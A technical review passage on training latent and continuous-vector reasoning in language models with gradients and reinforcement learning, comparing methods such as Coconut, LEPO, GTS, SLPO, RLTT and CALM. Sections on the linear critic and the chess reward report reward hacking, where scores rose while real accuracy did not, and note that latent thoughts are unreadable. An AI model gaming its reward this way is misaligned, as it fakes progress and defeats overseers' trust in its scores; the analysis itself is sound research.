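*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) replaced the stages with a single round of training in which one network has two tasks. It learns to write the solution and the answer as the teacher, and to produce six latent thoughts and then the answer as the student. An additional loss pulls the student's hidden states toward the teacher's in every layer at the token just before the answer, and treats the teacher's states as fixed. The latent thoughts therefore receive gradients from both the likelihood of the answer and the distance to the teacher's states. With GPT-2, CODI reached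 43.7% on GSM8K, compared with 44.1% for written reasoning. The gap was wider with the larger Llama 3.2 1B, at 55.6% compared with 61.6%.

Looped models do their latent computation within each position. They run the same stack of layers several times before emitting a token, so each token gets more computation without more text. Ouro, a looped model with versions of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, still writes a chain of thought in ordinary sampled tokens. A derivative can propagate through the loops within one position, but the sampled token blocks it between positions. In Coconut, it can propagate through the entire chain of thoughts because no token is sampled until the answer.

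### The gradient that deterministic thoughts already receive

When Kwiatkowski and colleagues rewarded written reasoning with the log-probability of a reference answer, the gradient split into a score term and a direct term. They prove a lemma that gives the same split for any reward that depends on the model's own parameters. If z is a sampled chain of thought and R_θ(z) its reward, then

∇E[R_θ(z)] = E[ R_θ(z) · ∇log π_θ(z) + ∇R_θ(z) ]

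The proof uses the product rule, since θ now appears in both factors of π_θ(z) · R_θ(z). The direct term, on the right, treats the sampled chain as fixed text.

The lemma concerns sampled reasoning, but it is easy to see what changes when sampling stops. For a given question, Coconut produces exactly one chain of thoughts. There is no probability distribution over chains left to differentiate, so the score term disappears. The direct term stays and gains a new part, because the thoughts are no longer fixed text and change with θ. For a reference answer a and thoughts h₁ to hₙ, the gradient of log π_θ(a | question, h₁, …, hₙ) is

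(derivative with the thoughts held fixed) + Σ (∂log π/∂hᵢ) · (dhᵢ/dθ)

The sum is the pathwise gradient. For each thought, backpropagation computes which small change to the vector would make the reference answer more probable, and then which parameter change would move the vector in that direction. Early thoughts also affect the answer by changing later ones, and the factor dhᵢ/dθ includes these indirect effects.

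In its last stage, Coconut minimizes the negative of this same log-probability. Coconut describes this as supervised training, but it is also reward maximization with a pathwise gradient if the reward is the likelihood of a known answer. The gradient has none of the noise that REINFORCE gets from sampling the reasoning. The chain is also short, with six thoughts compared with up to 50 sampling steps in DRaFT, although each thought requires a full pass through the network and the passes must run one after another.

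This leaves little room for evaluator exploitation of the kind that fools a reward model, because the answer comes from the dataset and the model can raise its score only by making that answer more probable. It may still do so by memorizing or finding a shortcut, in which case a higher likelihood would not mean better reasoning.

### With a verifier, the reward is still only a number

In reinforcement learning, the model usually samples its own answer and a verifier checks it, so there is no fixed answer to score. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one with probability sigmoid(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The verifier returns 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one, so the average reward is sigmoid(θ). At θ = 0, both answers have probability 0.5, and the slope of the average reward is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

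The score-function gradient estimates this number from samples, without differentiating the verifier. When the model gives the correct answer, the derivative of its log-probability is 0.5 and the reward is 1, so the estimate is 0.5. When it gives the wrong answer, the reward is 0 and so is the estimate. The average is 0.25. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.5 as a baseline makes the estimate exactly 0.25 on every draw, because a correct answer gives 0.5 × 0.5 and a wrong one gives (−0.5) × (−0.5).

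Now suppose a latent thought determines θ. For simplicity, let the thought be a single number h that depends on a parameter φ, and let θ = w · h for some weight w, with h = 0 at the start. By the chain rule, the gradient for φ is 0.25 · w · dh/dφ. The derivative passes back through the thought, but it starts at the log-probability of the sampled answer, and the reward only multiplies it.

Coconut with a verifier backpropagates through the thoughts but not through the evaluator, which affects how the model can come to exploit the evaluator's errors. If the verifier mistakenly accepts a malformed string, the update cannot favor that string until the model happens to write it. A derivative of the evaluator, where one exists, could move the model toward such a string before it had ever produced one.

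### Reinforcement learning on latent reasoners

In Coconut, all the answers in a GRPO group follow from identical thoughts, so they differ only in their wording or final guess, and GRPO cannot compare better reasoning with worse. The thoughts can still receive a gradient through the answer tokens, as in the example above, but *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) identifies the lack of randomness in the thoughts as the structural reason that GRPO fails on Coconut-style models.

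In *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs*, Özeren and Assenmacher (2025) trained one version of Qwen2.5 1.5B to write its reasoning and another to use six latent thoughts, then applied GRPO to both with the same 10,000 problems. The table gives single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems, and the chance of at least one correct answer in four attempts on GSM8K.

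| Model | MATH-500, one attempt (%) | GSM8K, four attempts (%) | Tokens per MATH-500 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 22.0 | 76.0 | 290 |
| Written reasoning + GRPO | 38.7 | 82.5 | 366 |
| Latent thoughts | 8.5 | 29.9 | 19 |
| Latent thoughts + GRPO | 9.2 | 24.1 | 18 |

GRPO raised the MATH-500 score of the model that writes out its reasoning by almost 17 points, but hardly improved the latent model's. Özeren and Assenmacher point out that the latent model has no intermediate tokens whose probability GRPO could raise, and that it can't learn to reason for longer because the number of thoughts is fixed. Another cause may be that only about 9% of the latent model's answers were correct, so many groups probably contained no correct answer and the correctness reward gave no signal for them. The comparison is also uneven because the latent model uses six vectors and the other model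 uses hundreds of tokens. Running more latent steps at test time didn't help, though the model had never trained with more than six.

*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stronger result. Its model, SWITCH, starts from Qwen3-8B and writes most of its solution in text, but it can emit a token that opens a short block of latent thoughts. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, SWITCH scored 79.3% on MATH-500. The same base model scored 80.6% with supervised training on written reasoning, and the best purely latent alternative tested scored 53.6%. The written baseline had no reinforcement learning, so the comparison is not evidence that latent thoughts match written reasoning when both get the same training. The 79.3% figure is also uncertain, because the paper reports it once for the whole test and once for only the problems on which the model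 used latent mode, and an appendix gives 72.6% for the default version.

SWITCH still writes about 1,700 tokens per problem, and GRPO trains only those tokens. The paper's abstract says that gradients propagate through the latent computation, but its appendix says the latent blocks run with gradient tracking off to save memory. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that the earlier supervised stages, rather than the reward, mainly shaped the latent vectors. SWITCH therefore shows that GRPO can improve a model with latent thoughts, but not that a reward can train the thoughts themselves.

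### A critic attached to the thoughts

Özeren and Assenmacher also tried to give the thoughts a direct training signal. They added a critic, a single linear layer that takes each latent thought as input and predicts whether the final answer will be correct. They first trained the critic on the verifier's outputs, then used the derivative of the critic's prediction to update the language model so that the prediction would rise. The critic served as a differentiable substitute for the verifier, which remained a black box.

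Training was unstable when the researchers alternated between updating the model and retraining the critic. With the critic frozen, the model's loss fell smoothly, which means the predicted reward rose, but accuracy did not improve. The version in their main results scored 8.4% on MATH-500, compared with 8.5% before. They attribute this to reward hacking and to the critic becoming less accurate as the model changed.

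The critic was probably easy to exploit because it was linear. A linear layer's gradient points in the same direction at every input, so the model could raise the predicted reward on any problem by shifting all its thoughts in that direction, and the shift need not change the answer. The training curves and test scores fit this explanation but don't confirm it, and they come from one small model. Still, the predicted reward rose while accuracy stayed flat, which resembles what happened when Su and colleagues trained a video generator against a frozen reward head that read its latents.

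### Giving credit to every loop

For looped models, Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, argue that GRPO assigns credit in the wrong place. A looped model could produce token probabilities after every loop, but it samples from those of the last loop, and GRPO uses only these. For each token, with advantage A and T loops, its gradient is

A · ∇log P⁽ᵀ⁾(token)

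Their method, RLTT (Reward Latent Thought Trajectories), also computes the probability that each earlier loop would have given to the same token, and uses a weighted sum:

A · Σ ωₜ · ∇log P⁽ᵗ⁾(token)

The weights ωₜ add up to one. In the main experiments, they come from a part of Ouro that estimates, after each loop, the probability that the computation should stop there.

GRPO applies its loss only to the last loop's output, but its gradient still reaches the earlier loops by backpropagation because that output depends on them. RLTT adds terms for the earlier loops' log-probabilities, which give the gradient a shorter path to those loops. These terms also change the objective, because the earlier loops did not produce the sampled token and their log-probabilities do not belong to the score-function gradient of the average reward. In effect, RLTT trains each loop to predict the tokens of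 successful answers early. Both methods use the reward only as a number.

| Ouro 2.6B | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | BeyondAIME (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 75.6 | 13.3 | 5.0 | 93.6 |
| GRPO | 79.0 | 16.7 | 6.0 | 93.9 |
| RLTT | 86.0 | 33.3 | 16.0 | 94.0 |

The smaller Ouro model showed the same pattern, except on GSM8K, where RLTT scored 90.3% and GRPO 91.7%. AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, has only 30 problems a year, so the difference there is five problems. The MATH-500 result is more reliable because that benchmark has 500 problems.

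Part of RLTT's gain comes from shorter answers, because the tests cut off long ones. Its solutions became much shorter during training, although the reward did not depend on length. Before any reinforcement learning, raising the limit from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens increased the 2.6B Ouro model's score on MATH-500 from 67.8% to 79.6%. Williams and Tureci allowed GRPO more tokens than RLTT on MATH-500 and GSM8K, and RLTT kept its lead at 4,096 tokens, so the cutoff doesn't explain the whole gain. But they attribute the largest gains, which were on the hardest tests, mainly to reaching the answer before the token limit.

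### Do the models use their latent thoughts?

A gradient into a latent thought can improve an answer only if the answer depends on the thought. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested for this dependence in GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI by removing all the thoughts at test time. Their control was a model with fixed pause tokens that went through Coconut's training stages but never fed a hidden state back.

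| Model | ProsQA, with thoughts → without (%) | GSM8K, with thoughts → without (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 → 97.8 | 35.7 → 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 → 80.0 | 41.8 → 25.6 |
| Pause tokens | 95.4 → 95.6 | 26.4 → 21.4 |

The thoughts made no measurable difference on the logic puzzles, where Coconut had its most impressive result. Hao and colleagues had interpreted the thoughts as a search that keeps several paths open at once, because the probabilities the model assigned to possible next steps were spread over several branches and later narrowed. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in the pause-token model, so feeding hidden states back into the model can't be the cause. The staged training probably contributed more to the high scores.

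The thoughts do seem to matter on arithmetic, but removing them exaggerates how much. Without them, Coconut scored well below the 16.5% that Hao and colleagues measured for a model trained to answer directly, so some of the loss must come from running the model in a way it was never trained for. Another version of Coconut, trained on a random mixture of stages, improved from 30.8% to 39.1% without thoughts, perhaps because it went back to writing out its steps.

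A second experiment avoids this difficulty. The researchers ran a model on one problem, then on another with a different answer, and copied internal states from the first run into the second. If the output moves toward the first answer, the copied states carry information about the first problem. On arithmetic, copying all the thoughts together restored the first answer better than copying any other set of positions, in both Coconut and CODI. On the logic puzzles, copying the thoughts did not restore the first answer at all. The arithmetic result is better evidence that arithmetic thoughts contain something specific to the problem.

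The evidence for SWITCH is weaker than Yang and colleagues suggest. They took problems that the model had solved using latent mode and replaced its latent vectors. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.3% with zero vectors, but only to 90.5% with random vectors of the original magnitude, and to 81.0% when the model skipped the latent steps. They conclude that the latent step performs important computation. But since random vectors do almost as well as the real ones, accuracy seems to depend more on having a vector of normal magnitude than on its content. The percentages would also fit a sample of only 21 problems, in which case the results for random vectors and skipping differ by two problems.

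A large enough change to a latent thought can change a model's answer even when the model doesn't need that thought. Aswal and colleagues used the gradient to find the few directions in each thought to which the loss was most sensitive. On the logic puzzles, deleting these directions left accuracy intact, but strongly amplifying them changed Coconut's answers far more often than amplifying random directions did. On arithmetic, deleting them lowered accuracy, while deleting the same number of random directions had no effect. An optimizer that uses the gradient to change a latent thought would therefore move it along the directions that control the answer, even in models that don't normally need their thoughts.

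## Reinforcement learning on sampled continuous thoughts

In Coconut, a derivative can pass back through every latent thought, but researchers who train such thoughts with reinforcement learning mostly use the reward's value without differentiating it. The main obstacle is still the verifier, which provides no derivative. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) say they chose a GRPO-style method in *GTS* for this reason, even though everything they train is continuous.

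Coconut's deterministic thoughts don't suit a score-function method either. GRPO can't compare better reasoning with worse when every attempt produces the same thoughts, and the thoughts have no probability that an update could raise or lower. Researchers have therefore had to add randomness and then find something to use as the log-probability.

### Ways to make a thought random

Instead of the hidden state, many methods feed back a weighted average of token embeddings, using the model's next-token probabilities as weights. This average is deterministic, so they add randomness. LEPO (Latent Reasoning Policy Optimization), by Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), uses Gumbel-softmax, the relaxation that turns noisy log-probabilities into weights. SofT-GRPO, by Zhi Zheng and Wee Sun Lee (2025), also uses Gumbel noise. Soft Tokens, by Natasha Butt and colleagues (2025), adds Gaussian noise to the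 embeddings. HRPO, by Zhenrui Yue and colleagues (2025), gets its randomness from an ordinary sampled token, which it mixes with a latent at every step.

Other methods keep Coconut's hidden states. GTS (Gaussian Thought Sampler) adds Gaussian noise to them, and a small network learns the size and direction of that noise. SLPO (Surrogate Latent Policy Optimization) gets its randomness from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on each run.

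Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of Gumbel noise on Qwen2.5-7B before any training, using MATH-500. The noise left average accuracy about the same but made the model more likely to solve a problem at least once in 32 attempts. Some problems that the model solved less than 20% of the time without noise rose to between 20% and 50%. GRPO can learn more from such problems because fewer groups contain only wrong answers.

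### One full update in LEPO

For Qwen2.5-7B, LEPO worked best with 64 latent thoughts and a temperature of 0.5. One update goes as follows:

1. The model starts eight attempts at a problem. At each of the first 64 positions, it computes a probability π_k for every token k, adds Gumbel noise, and applies a softmax at temperature 0.5 to get weights z_k. The weighted average of the token embeddings is the input for the next position.
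2. After the latent positions, the model samples ordinary tokens until it has written an answer.
3. The verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and A is the attempt's advantage within its group, as in GRPO.
4. The optimizer increases one quantity at the discrete positions and another at the latent ones:

discrete position: A · log π(sampled token)

latent position: A · Σ z_k · log π_k

It also averages over the length of each attempt and applies a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

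The two lines become the same if z puts all its weight on one token. As an example of the latent line, suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the noise is −0.3, 1.0 and 0.4. The weights are then about 0.22, 0.75 and 0.03, so the noise has changed the thought from mostly the first token to mostly the second. The derivative with respect to the three logits (the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities) is A times the difference between the weights and the probabilities. If two of the eight attempts were correct and this was one of them, A is about 1.73, and the derivative is −0.65, +0.78 and −0.13. The update makes the model more likely to produce this mixture again. If the attempt was wrong, A is about −0.58, and the update is in the opposite direction and a third as large.

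LEPO therefore treats the sampled mixture as a label to imitate or avoid. The update does not indicate which change to the mixture would have improved the answer.

The latent line also only approximates the score-function gradient, and Zhou and colleagues call it a surrogate. The exact gradient would use the gradient of the sampled weights' log-density, which averages to zero when it isn't weighted by reward. The difference between z and π does not average to zero, because at this temperature the weights are on average more evenly spread than the probabilities. Subtracting the group's mean reward roughly cancels this offset, but the result is still not the exact gradient.

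### Several answers from one thought

A model can guess the right answer after a poor thought, or get it wrong after a good one, because it samples the answer as well as the thought. LEPO still gives the thought and the answer the same advantage. *Latent Thought Credit* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the credit for each by sampling several answers from every thought.

In their main setting, the model produces two random latent thoughts for a problem, where one "thought" means a whole sequence of latent positions. It then freezes the context after each thought and samples four answers from it. The average reward of the four answers estimates the thought's value:

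value of thought i ≈ (r_i1 + r_i2 + r_i3 + r_i4) / 4

Suppose three of the first thought's four answers are correct, and two of the second's four. The thoughts' estimated values are then 0.75 and 0.5, which normalize to advantages of +1 and −1. The answers' advantages are computed separately, relative to the average over all eight answers, so each correct answer gets about +0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29. The optimizer therefore makes the second thought less likely while making its two correct answers more likely.

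The example also shows a weakness of using only two thoughts. Dividing by the standard deviation always gives +1 and −1 unless the averages tie, so a lead of one answer counts as much as a lead of four.

Latent Thought Credit also has a matching loss, which pulls the model's noiseless mixture toward the sampled thoughts and gives more weight to those with higher advantages. Thoughts with advantages of +1 and −1, for example, get weights of 0.88 and 0.12.

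Zhao and colleagues measured how noisy the credit is on 256 problems from GSM8K. Before reinforcement learning, the variance was about 0.024 between the true values of different thoughts and about 0.038 between answers from one thought. After training, these variances were 0.004 and 0.057. Averaging four answers cuts the second variance to about 0.014, still more than three times the first.

They also measured how often the estimates ranked two thoughts in the wrong order, counting ties as half an error, so that guessing would give 0.5. With four answers per thought, the error rate was 0.315 before training and 0.445 after it. By the end, the estimates barely distinguished better thoughts from worse ones. This may do little harm, because the thoughts had become nearly equal in value, but it also means that the model could learn little about them late in training.

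### Noise in hidden states

A mixture of embeddings comes from token probabilities, which can substitute for the missing action probability. GTS and SLPO use hidden states, which don't come from token probabilities, so both have to build a probability density for the hidden state.

GTS leaves the Coconut or CODI model frozen and uses a small network that takes each hidden state and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every coordinate. GTS then draws noise ε from a standard normal distribution and adds z = μ + σε to the hidden state. The derivative of the log-density of z with respect to μ is ε/σ, as in DDPO for image generators. Training therefore moves the mean toward draws from well-rewarded attempts.

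The amount of noise mattered less than where it went. Wang and colleagues measured how much the best of 32 random attempts raised the log-odds of the correct answer's first token, compared with Coconut's deterministic thoughts. The gain was 1.84 for GTS, 1.09 for light dropout and 0.34 for fixed Gaussian noise. For heavy dropout it was −0.87, so even the best of 32 attempts was on average worse than no noise. With many attempts per problem, the share of GSM8K problems with at least one correct answer rose from about 35% to 55% for Coconut and from about 48% to 58% for CODI. Benefiting from these gains requires some way to recognize the correct answer among as many as 128 attempts. With a single attempt, the evaluation adds no noise, so GTS has no effect.

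SLPO, from *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026), trains the reasoning model itself. It runs the network four times on the same preceding thoughts, with different random dropout each time, and computes the mean and variance of the four resulting states. It then treats the thought the model actually used as a draw from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. When an attempt does well, the update moves the mean toward the sampled thought. The paper proves that this update approximates the true gradient if this surrogate distribution's score is close enough to that of the real sampling process, but it doesn't measure how close it is.

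SLPO also trains a stopping head, which determines after each thought whether the model should answer. The table shows the models' GSM8K results before and after SLPO.

| Model | One attempt without noise (%) | At least one correct in 16 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 34.1 → 35.6 | 49.1 → 51.6 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 42.3 → 42.8 | 54.4 → 56.7 |
| Coconut, Llama 3.2 1B | 21.2 → 22.4 | 38.1 → 41.9 |
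| CODI, Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2 → 55.3 | 67.5 → 70.3 |

The gains are consistent but small, and some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning and the stopping head rather than the training signal. The original models used six thoughts, while SLPO allowed up to twelve, and the GPT-2 version of CODI used nearly all twelve.

### Reparameterized noise and a differentiated reward

These methods usually don't differentiate the reward, even though the papers often use the word "reparameterization". A method can take a pathwise gradient through the noise and still treat the reward as a number that it doesn't differentiate.

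Write a random thought as z = g(θ, ε), and let the model sample an answer a after it. The gradient of the average reward is then

E[ R(a) · ( ∇log π(a | z) with z held fixed + (∂log π(a | z)/∂z) · (dz/dθ) ) ]

The second term in the brackets does carry a derivative through the thought and into the logits or means that produced it. But as with Coconut's deterministic thoughts, that derivative starts from the log-probability of the sampled answer, and R(a) only multiplies it. A gradient that differentiated the reward would instead be

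E[ (∂R/∂z) · (dz/dθ) ]

which requires an evaluator whose score changes smoothly with z.

Reparameterizing the noise can reduce the variance of the gradient estimate, as an example with a one-number thought shows. Let the thought be h = φ + ε, where φ is the parameter to train and ε is standard normal noise, and let the model answer correctly with probability sigmoid(h). The reward is 1 or 0, and we subtract a baseline of 0.5. At φ = 0, the gradient of the average reward is about 0.207. The first way to estimate it holds h fixed and multiplies the reward, after subtracting the baseline, by the score of the thought, which is ε. This estimate has a variance of about 0.207. The second way multiplies the same quantity by the derivative of the answer's log-probability, passed back through h to φ. It gives the same average with a variance of about 0.009. Neither estimate uses a derivative of the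 verifier.

GTS uses the first approach, although it draws its samples with the reparameterized formula z = μ + σε. Its update treats the sampled z as fixed. The log-density depends on μ only through (z − μ)/σ, which equals ε, so if the derivative also passed through z, μ's direct effect and its effect through z would cancel, and the mean would get no gradient. SLPO also stops gradients at the sampled thoughts, and Latent Thought Credit stops gradients through its advantages. Soft Tokens uses RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each reward with the average of the others in its group and needs only the values of the rewards.

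*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) applies the second approach to a chess-playing model, with one change. In this adaptation of SofT-GRPO, the model adds Gumbel noise to its logits at each thought position and feeds back the embedding of the token with the highest noisy logit. The backward pass uses the straight-through estimator, which differentiates through the softmax weights instead. This lets the reward influence the thoughts through backpropagation, but the derivative is biased and starts from the log-probability of the text that follows.

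Latent Thought Flow (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest of these methods to differentiating a reward. It draws each thought from a normal distribution with a learned mean and spread. One of its losses trains the model to sample chains of thoughts in proportion to their reward, so a chain with reward 0.9 should come up three times as often as one with reward 0.3. The reward adds the verifier's output to a measure of the reference answer's likelihood under the model, then discounts the total for every extra thought. Another loss is the negative log-likelihood of the reference answer, whose derivative does pass back through the sampled thoughts. Coconut maximizes the same likelihood, but with deterministic thoughts.

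The likelihood part of the reward in the first loss is also differentiable, but Zou and colleagues block its gradient. The first loss is small when the rewards at different stopping points match the probabilities of reaching those points. Without this block, the model could reduce the loss by changing the part of the reward it computes instead of sampling better thoughts.

| Method | Source of randomness | How the reward trains a thought | Is the reward differentiated? |
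|---|---|---|---|
| LEPO | Gumbel noise | Advantage times weighted log-probabilities | No |
| Latent Thought Credit | Gumbel noise | A similar term with averaged rewards, plus matching | No |
| GTS | Learned Gaussian noise | Advantage times a ratio of densities | No |
| SLPO | Dropout | Advantage times a fitted log-density | No |
| Chess model | Gumbel noise | Advantage times the log-probability of later text | No |
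| Latent Thought Flow | Learned Gaussian noise | Sampling in proportion to reward | No, but a separate loss differentiates the answer's likelihood |

### How much training the thoughts helps

Several of these papers compare the same methods, so readers can check their results against each other. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt. The GRPO results are for training on ordinary written reasoning.

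| Test | GRPO | Soft Tokens | HRPO | LEPO | Latent Thought Credit | SLPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B, six math benchmarks | 43.5 | 43.3 | 40.0 | 45.3 | – | – |
| Zhou and colleagues: Llama 3.2 3B, the same six | 27.7 | 27.0 | 26.7 | 29.8 | – | – |
| Zhao and colleagues: Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, five math and science benchmarks | 68.5 | – | 69.3 | – | 70.2 | – |
| Zhao and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same five | 68.5 | – | 74.1 | – | 75.3 | – |
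| You and colleagues: Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 45.6 | 45.0 | 33.3 | 40.6 | – | 46.7 |
| You and colleagues: Llama 3.2 1B, MATH-500 | 25.8 | 22.4 | 18.2 | 24.8 | – | 27.2 |

Each new method scores highest in the paper that introduces it, but the ranking of the other methods varies between papers. HRPO outperforms GRPO in Zhao and colleagues' tests but does worse than GRPO in the other two papers. LEPO scores about two points higher than GRPO in its own paper, but lower on both benchmarks when You and colleagues run it on a smaller model. Differences of one or two points between these methods probably depend as much on tuning as on how each method trains its continuous thoughts. For example, Zhou and colleagues used MATH-500 to choose LEPO's temperature and number of thoughts, and MATH-500 is also one of their six test sets.

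Latent Thought Credit leads GRPO by almost seven points on the 7B model, but more than half of that lead comes from one multiple-choice benchmark, ARC-Challenge. The GRPO-trained 7B model scored 61% on it, while the smaller 3B model scored 82%, so something evidently went wrong in the 7B GRPO run. Without ARC-Challenge, the lead is about three points.

Comparisons within a single paper are more informative. When Zhou and colleagues removed the noise from LEPO's thoughts, so that only the answer tokens got a direct training signal, the average for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 45.3% to 42.8%. Using latent thoughts at test time in a model trained with ordinary GRPO gave 43.8%. Both results suggest a small benefit from training on noisy thoughts. But LEPO's latent block covers only the first 64 positions of a response that can be 2,048 tokens long, so the model can still do much of its reasoning in ordinary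 text. This may be why deterministic thoughts did much better here than in Özeren and Assenmacher's GRPO experiment, which used only six thoughts and a very short answer.

In Zhao and colleagues' ablations, using four answers per thought instead of one raised the 3B model's GSM8K accuracy from 82.3% to 84.5%, but also quadrupled the number of answers per problem. At a fixed budget of eight answers, two thoughts with four answers each scored two points higher than four thoughts with two each. The gain seems to depend on several parts of the method together, since removing the matching loss lowered accuracy to 81.4%, below the 82.7% of plain GRPO.

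Zou and colleagues report a much larger effect. On Llama 3.2 1B, their objective averaged 59.7% on three benchmarks, compared with 47.5% when they used GRPO to explore latent thoughts, and it used about two thoughts per problem instead of twelve. These numbers call for caution because the baselines are weak. Zou and colleagues report 13.3% for CODI on GSM8K-style problems with Llama 3.2 1B, but the CODI paper reports 55.6% with the same base model, well above Latent Thought Flow's 37.1%.

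### A gradient into chess thoughts

Kshirsagar's experiment most directly tests whether a gradient path into the thoughts helps. The model, Qwen3-14B, produces four latent thoughts before it writes the rest of its explanation and a move. An illegal move or a false claim of checkmate gets a reward of −1, and any other legal move gets a score that depends on how far it falls short of the best move found by Stockfish, a chess engine. After supervised training, the model made legal moves on 48 of 100 test positions. GRPO with deterministic thoughts raised this to 61 in 150 steps.

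The run with Gumbel noise started from the same model and ran for the same number of steps. Finding a usable amount of noise took three attempts. At a temperature of 1, the noise rarely changed the model's first choice, so the thoughts hardly varied. At a temperature of 8, noise spread over a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens made the output incoherent. The final version kept only the 20 most likely tokens and used a temperature of 4. Switching to sampled tokens lowered the starting score to 44, and training then raised it to 50.

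The run with a gradient into its thoughts therefore ended 11 points lower. With 100 positions and one run of each kind, that gap is only about one and a half standard errors. The Gumbel run also had to adapt to a kind of thought that was new to the model. In the deterministic run, the probability of every later token depends on the thoughts, so Kshirsagar's statement that the gradient never reaches them is true only if the training code stops it there.

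Such a gradient may also have had little to improve, because the model hardly seems to use the content of its thoughts. When Kshirsagar replaced the deterministic thoughts with random vectors of similar size, the share of legal moves stayed at 48% in the model before GRPO and rose from 58% to 60% in the model after GRPO.

### Few signs of evaluator exploitation, and little room for it

The LEPO, Latent Thought Credit, GTS and SLPO papers don't measure evaluator exploitation. Their rewards leave limited room for it, because on a math problem with a known answer the training reward is almost the same as the test score. A model can still reach the right answer for bad reasons, especially on multiple-choice questions, where a random guess among four options earns the full reward a quarter of the time. Latent thoughts make this harder to detect because nobody can read them. Zhou and colleagues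 suggest decoding the most heavily weighted token at each position, which gives only an approximate account of the thought.

GTS is the only one of these four that adds a confidence bonus to the verifier's reward. Confidence raises the reward for a correct answer and lowers it for a wrong one. To limit how the sampler could exploit this, Wang and colleagues compare confidence only among the correct answers or only among the wrong answers to the same problem, so a general rise in confidence doesn't increase the reward. They also cap the bonus at 0.2, compared with 1 for correctness. The bonus improved the chance of finding at least one correct answer in many attempts, which is some evidence that it did no harm.

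The one clear case of exploitation comes from an earlier stage of the chess project, when the model still reasoned in words. The first version of the reward was the sum of points for making a legal move and points for making a good one. The legality points were easier to earn, and during GRPO training the quality of the moves fell below that of the supervised model. Kshirsagar fixed this by scoring quality only after a move had passed the legality check. The badly designed reward was enough to cause the exploitation, without latent thoughts or a derivative of the reward.

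## Language models that output vectors instead of tokens

A continuous-output model generates the answer itself as vectors, unlike the latent reasoners in the last two sections. It converts the vectors to tokens only in a decoding step, so a reward's derivative could in principle reach the output directly. CALM generates one vector at a time, while Flow Map Language Models refine a whole passage at once.

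### How CALM packs four tokens into a vector

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces CALM, which is designed to generate text with less compute. CALM compresses each chunk of K tokens, usually four, into one vector, so the language model runs once per chunk instead of once per token.

An autoencoder compresses four tokens into a vector. Its decoder then scores every vocabulary token at each of the four positions and picks the highest-scoring one. A vector of ten numbers was enough to recover over 99.9% of the tokens, but a language model could not learn to predict such vectors well, because a slight error could decode to unrelated text. Shao and colleagues therefore used 128 numbers and added noise while training the autoencoder. The noise settled at a standard deviation of about 0.3 per number, and the decoder still recovered more than 99.9%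 of the tokens.

A transformer reads the tokens so far and produces a hidden state h. A small network called the generative head combines h with random noise ε and outputs the next vector, z = g(h, ε), which is the form a pathwise gradient requires. The decoder turns z into four tokens, which the transformer reads at the next step. Feeding z back directly instead made the model noticeably worse.

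### A training loss that differentiates through samples

There are infinitely many possible vectors, so CALM can't assign each one a probability with a softmax, and the usual training on log-probabilities is unavailable. Shao and colleagues use an energy loss, which needs only samples. For each chunk, the head draws eight vectors from the same hidden state, and the encoder supplies 100 noisy versions of the correct one. The loss is

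2 · (average distance from generated to correct vectors) − (average distance between generated vectors)

Suppose a vector is a single number, and the correct value is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. A model that always outputs 0.5 is 0.5 away from the correct value, and any two of its draws are identical, so its loss is 1. A model that outputs 0 and 1 equally often is also 0.5 away on average, but two of its draws are 0.5 apart on average, which lowers the loss to 0.5. The expected loss is lowest when the model's distribution matches that of the data.

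Backpropagation carries the derivative of each distance through the sampled vector into the head and the transformer. CALM therefore uses a pathwise gradient from the start, but of a distance instead of a reward.

### Evaluation without perplexity

Perplexity, the standard measure of a language model, requires the probability that the model gives to real text. Shao and colleagues replace it with BrierLM, which compares two samples from the model with the real continuation. The score is 1 if at least one sample is right, 0 if both are wrong and differ, and −1 if both are wrong in the same way. On average this equals the Brier score,

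2P(y) − Σ P(x)²

where y is the real continuation and the sum runs over all possible ones. A model maximizes its expected score by matching the true probabilities. BrierLM combines the scores for sequences of one to four tokens into a number between 0 and 100. On ordinary transformers, which allow both measurements, it tracked the standard loss closely, with a correlation of −0.966.

A CALM model with 371 million parameters used 44% less computation in training than a transformer with 281 million, and scored 5.72 to the transformer's 6.05. The largest CALM, with 1.82 billion parameters, scored 8.53. A transformer less than half its size scored 8.98 but needed about 60% more computation per generated token. CALM therefore uses more parameters but generates text with less computation, at slightly lower quality.

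### Why a reward doesn't train CALM easily

GRPO and PPO need the log-probability of each sample, which CALM can't compute, so neither would work on it unchanged. One could add noise with a known density to the head's output, as GTS does with hidden states. But noise small enough to keep the text readable would rarely change a token, so the reward would carry little information about which noise was better.

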